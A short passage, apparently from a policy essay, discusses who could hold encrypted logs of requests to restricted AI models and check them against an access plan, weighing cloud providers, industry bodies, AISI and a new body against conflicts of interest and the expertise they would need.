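The log holder would also become an attractive target for thieves, because its files could contain dangerous answers from several companies' models. To reduce this risk, the developer could store encrypted logs that only the third party can unlock, so a thief would have to break into both parties' systems. The software that checks requests against the plan would still need to read them briefly, but the third party wouldn't have to keep a readable archive.

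It isn't obvious who should do the job. Amazon offers the Daybreak models through its cloud service, so a company other than the developer can evidently provide access to restricted models. But Amazon also builds competing models. An industry body would answer to the developers. AISI has technical skill and security clearances, but it is an evaluator itself and would be reading its peers' work, much as the CDC runs laboratories of the kind it inspects. A new body could avoid these conflicts, but it would need reviewers who can recognise a dangerous biology question. Many people with that skill already work for developers or evaluators.
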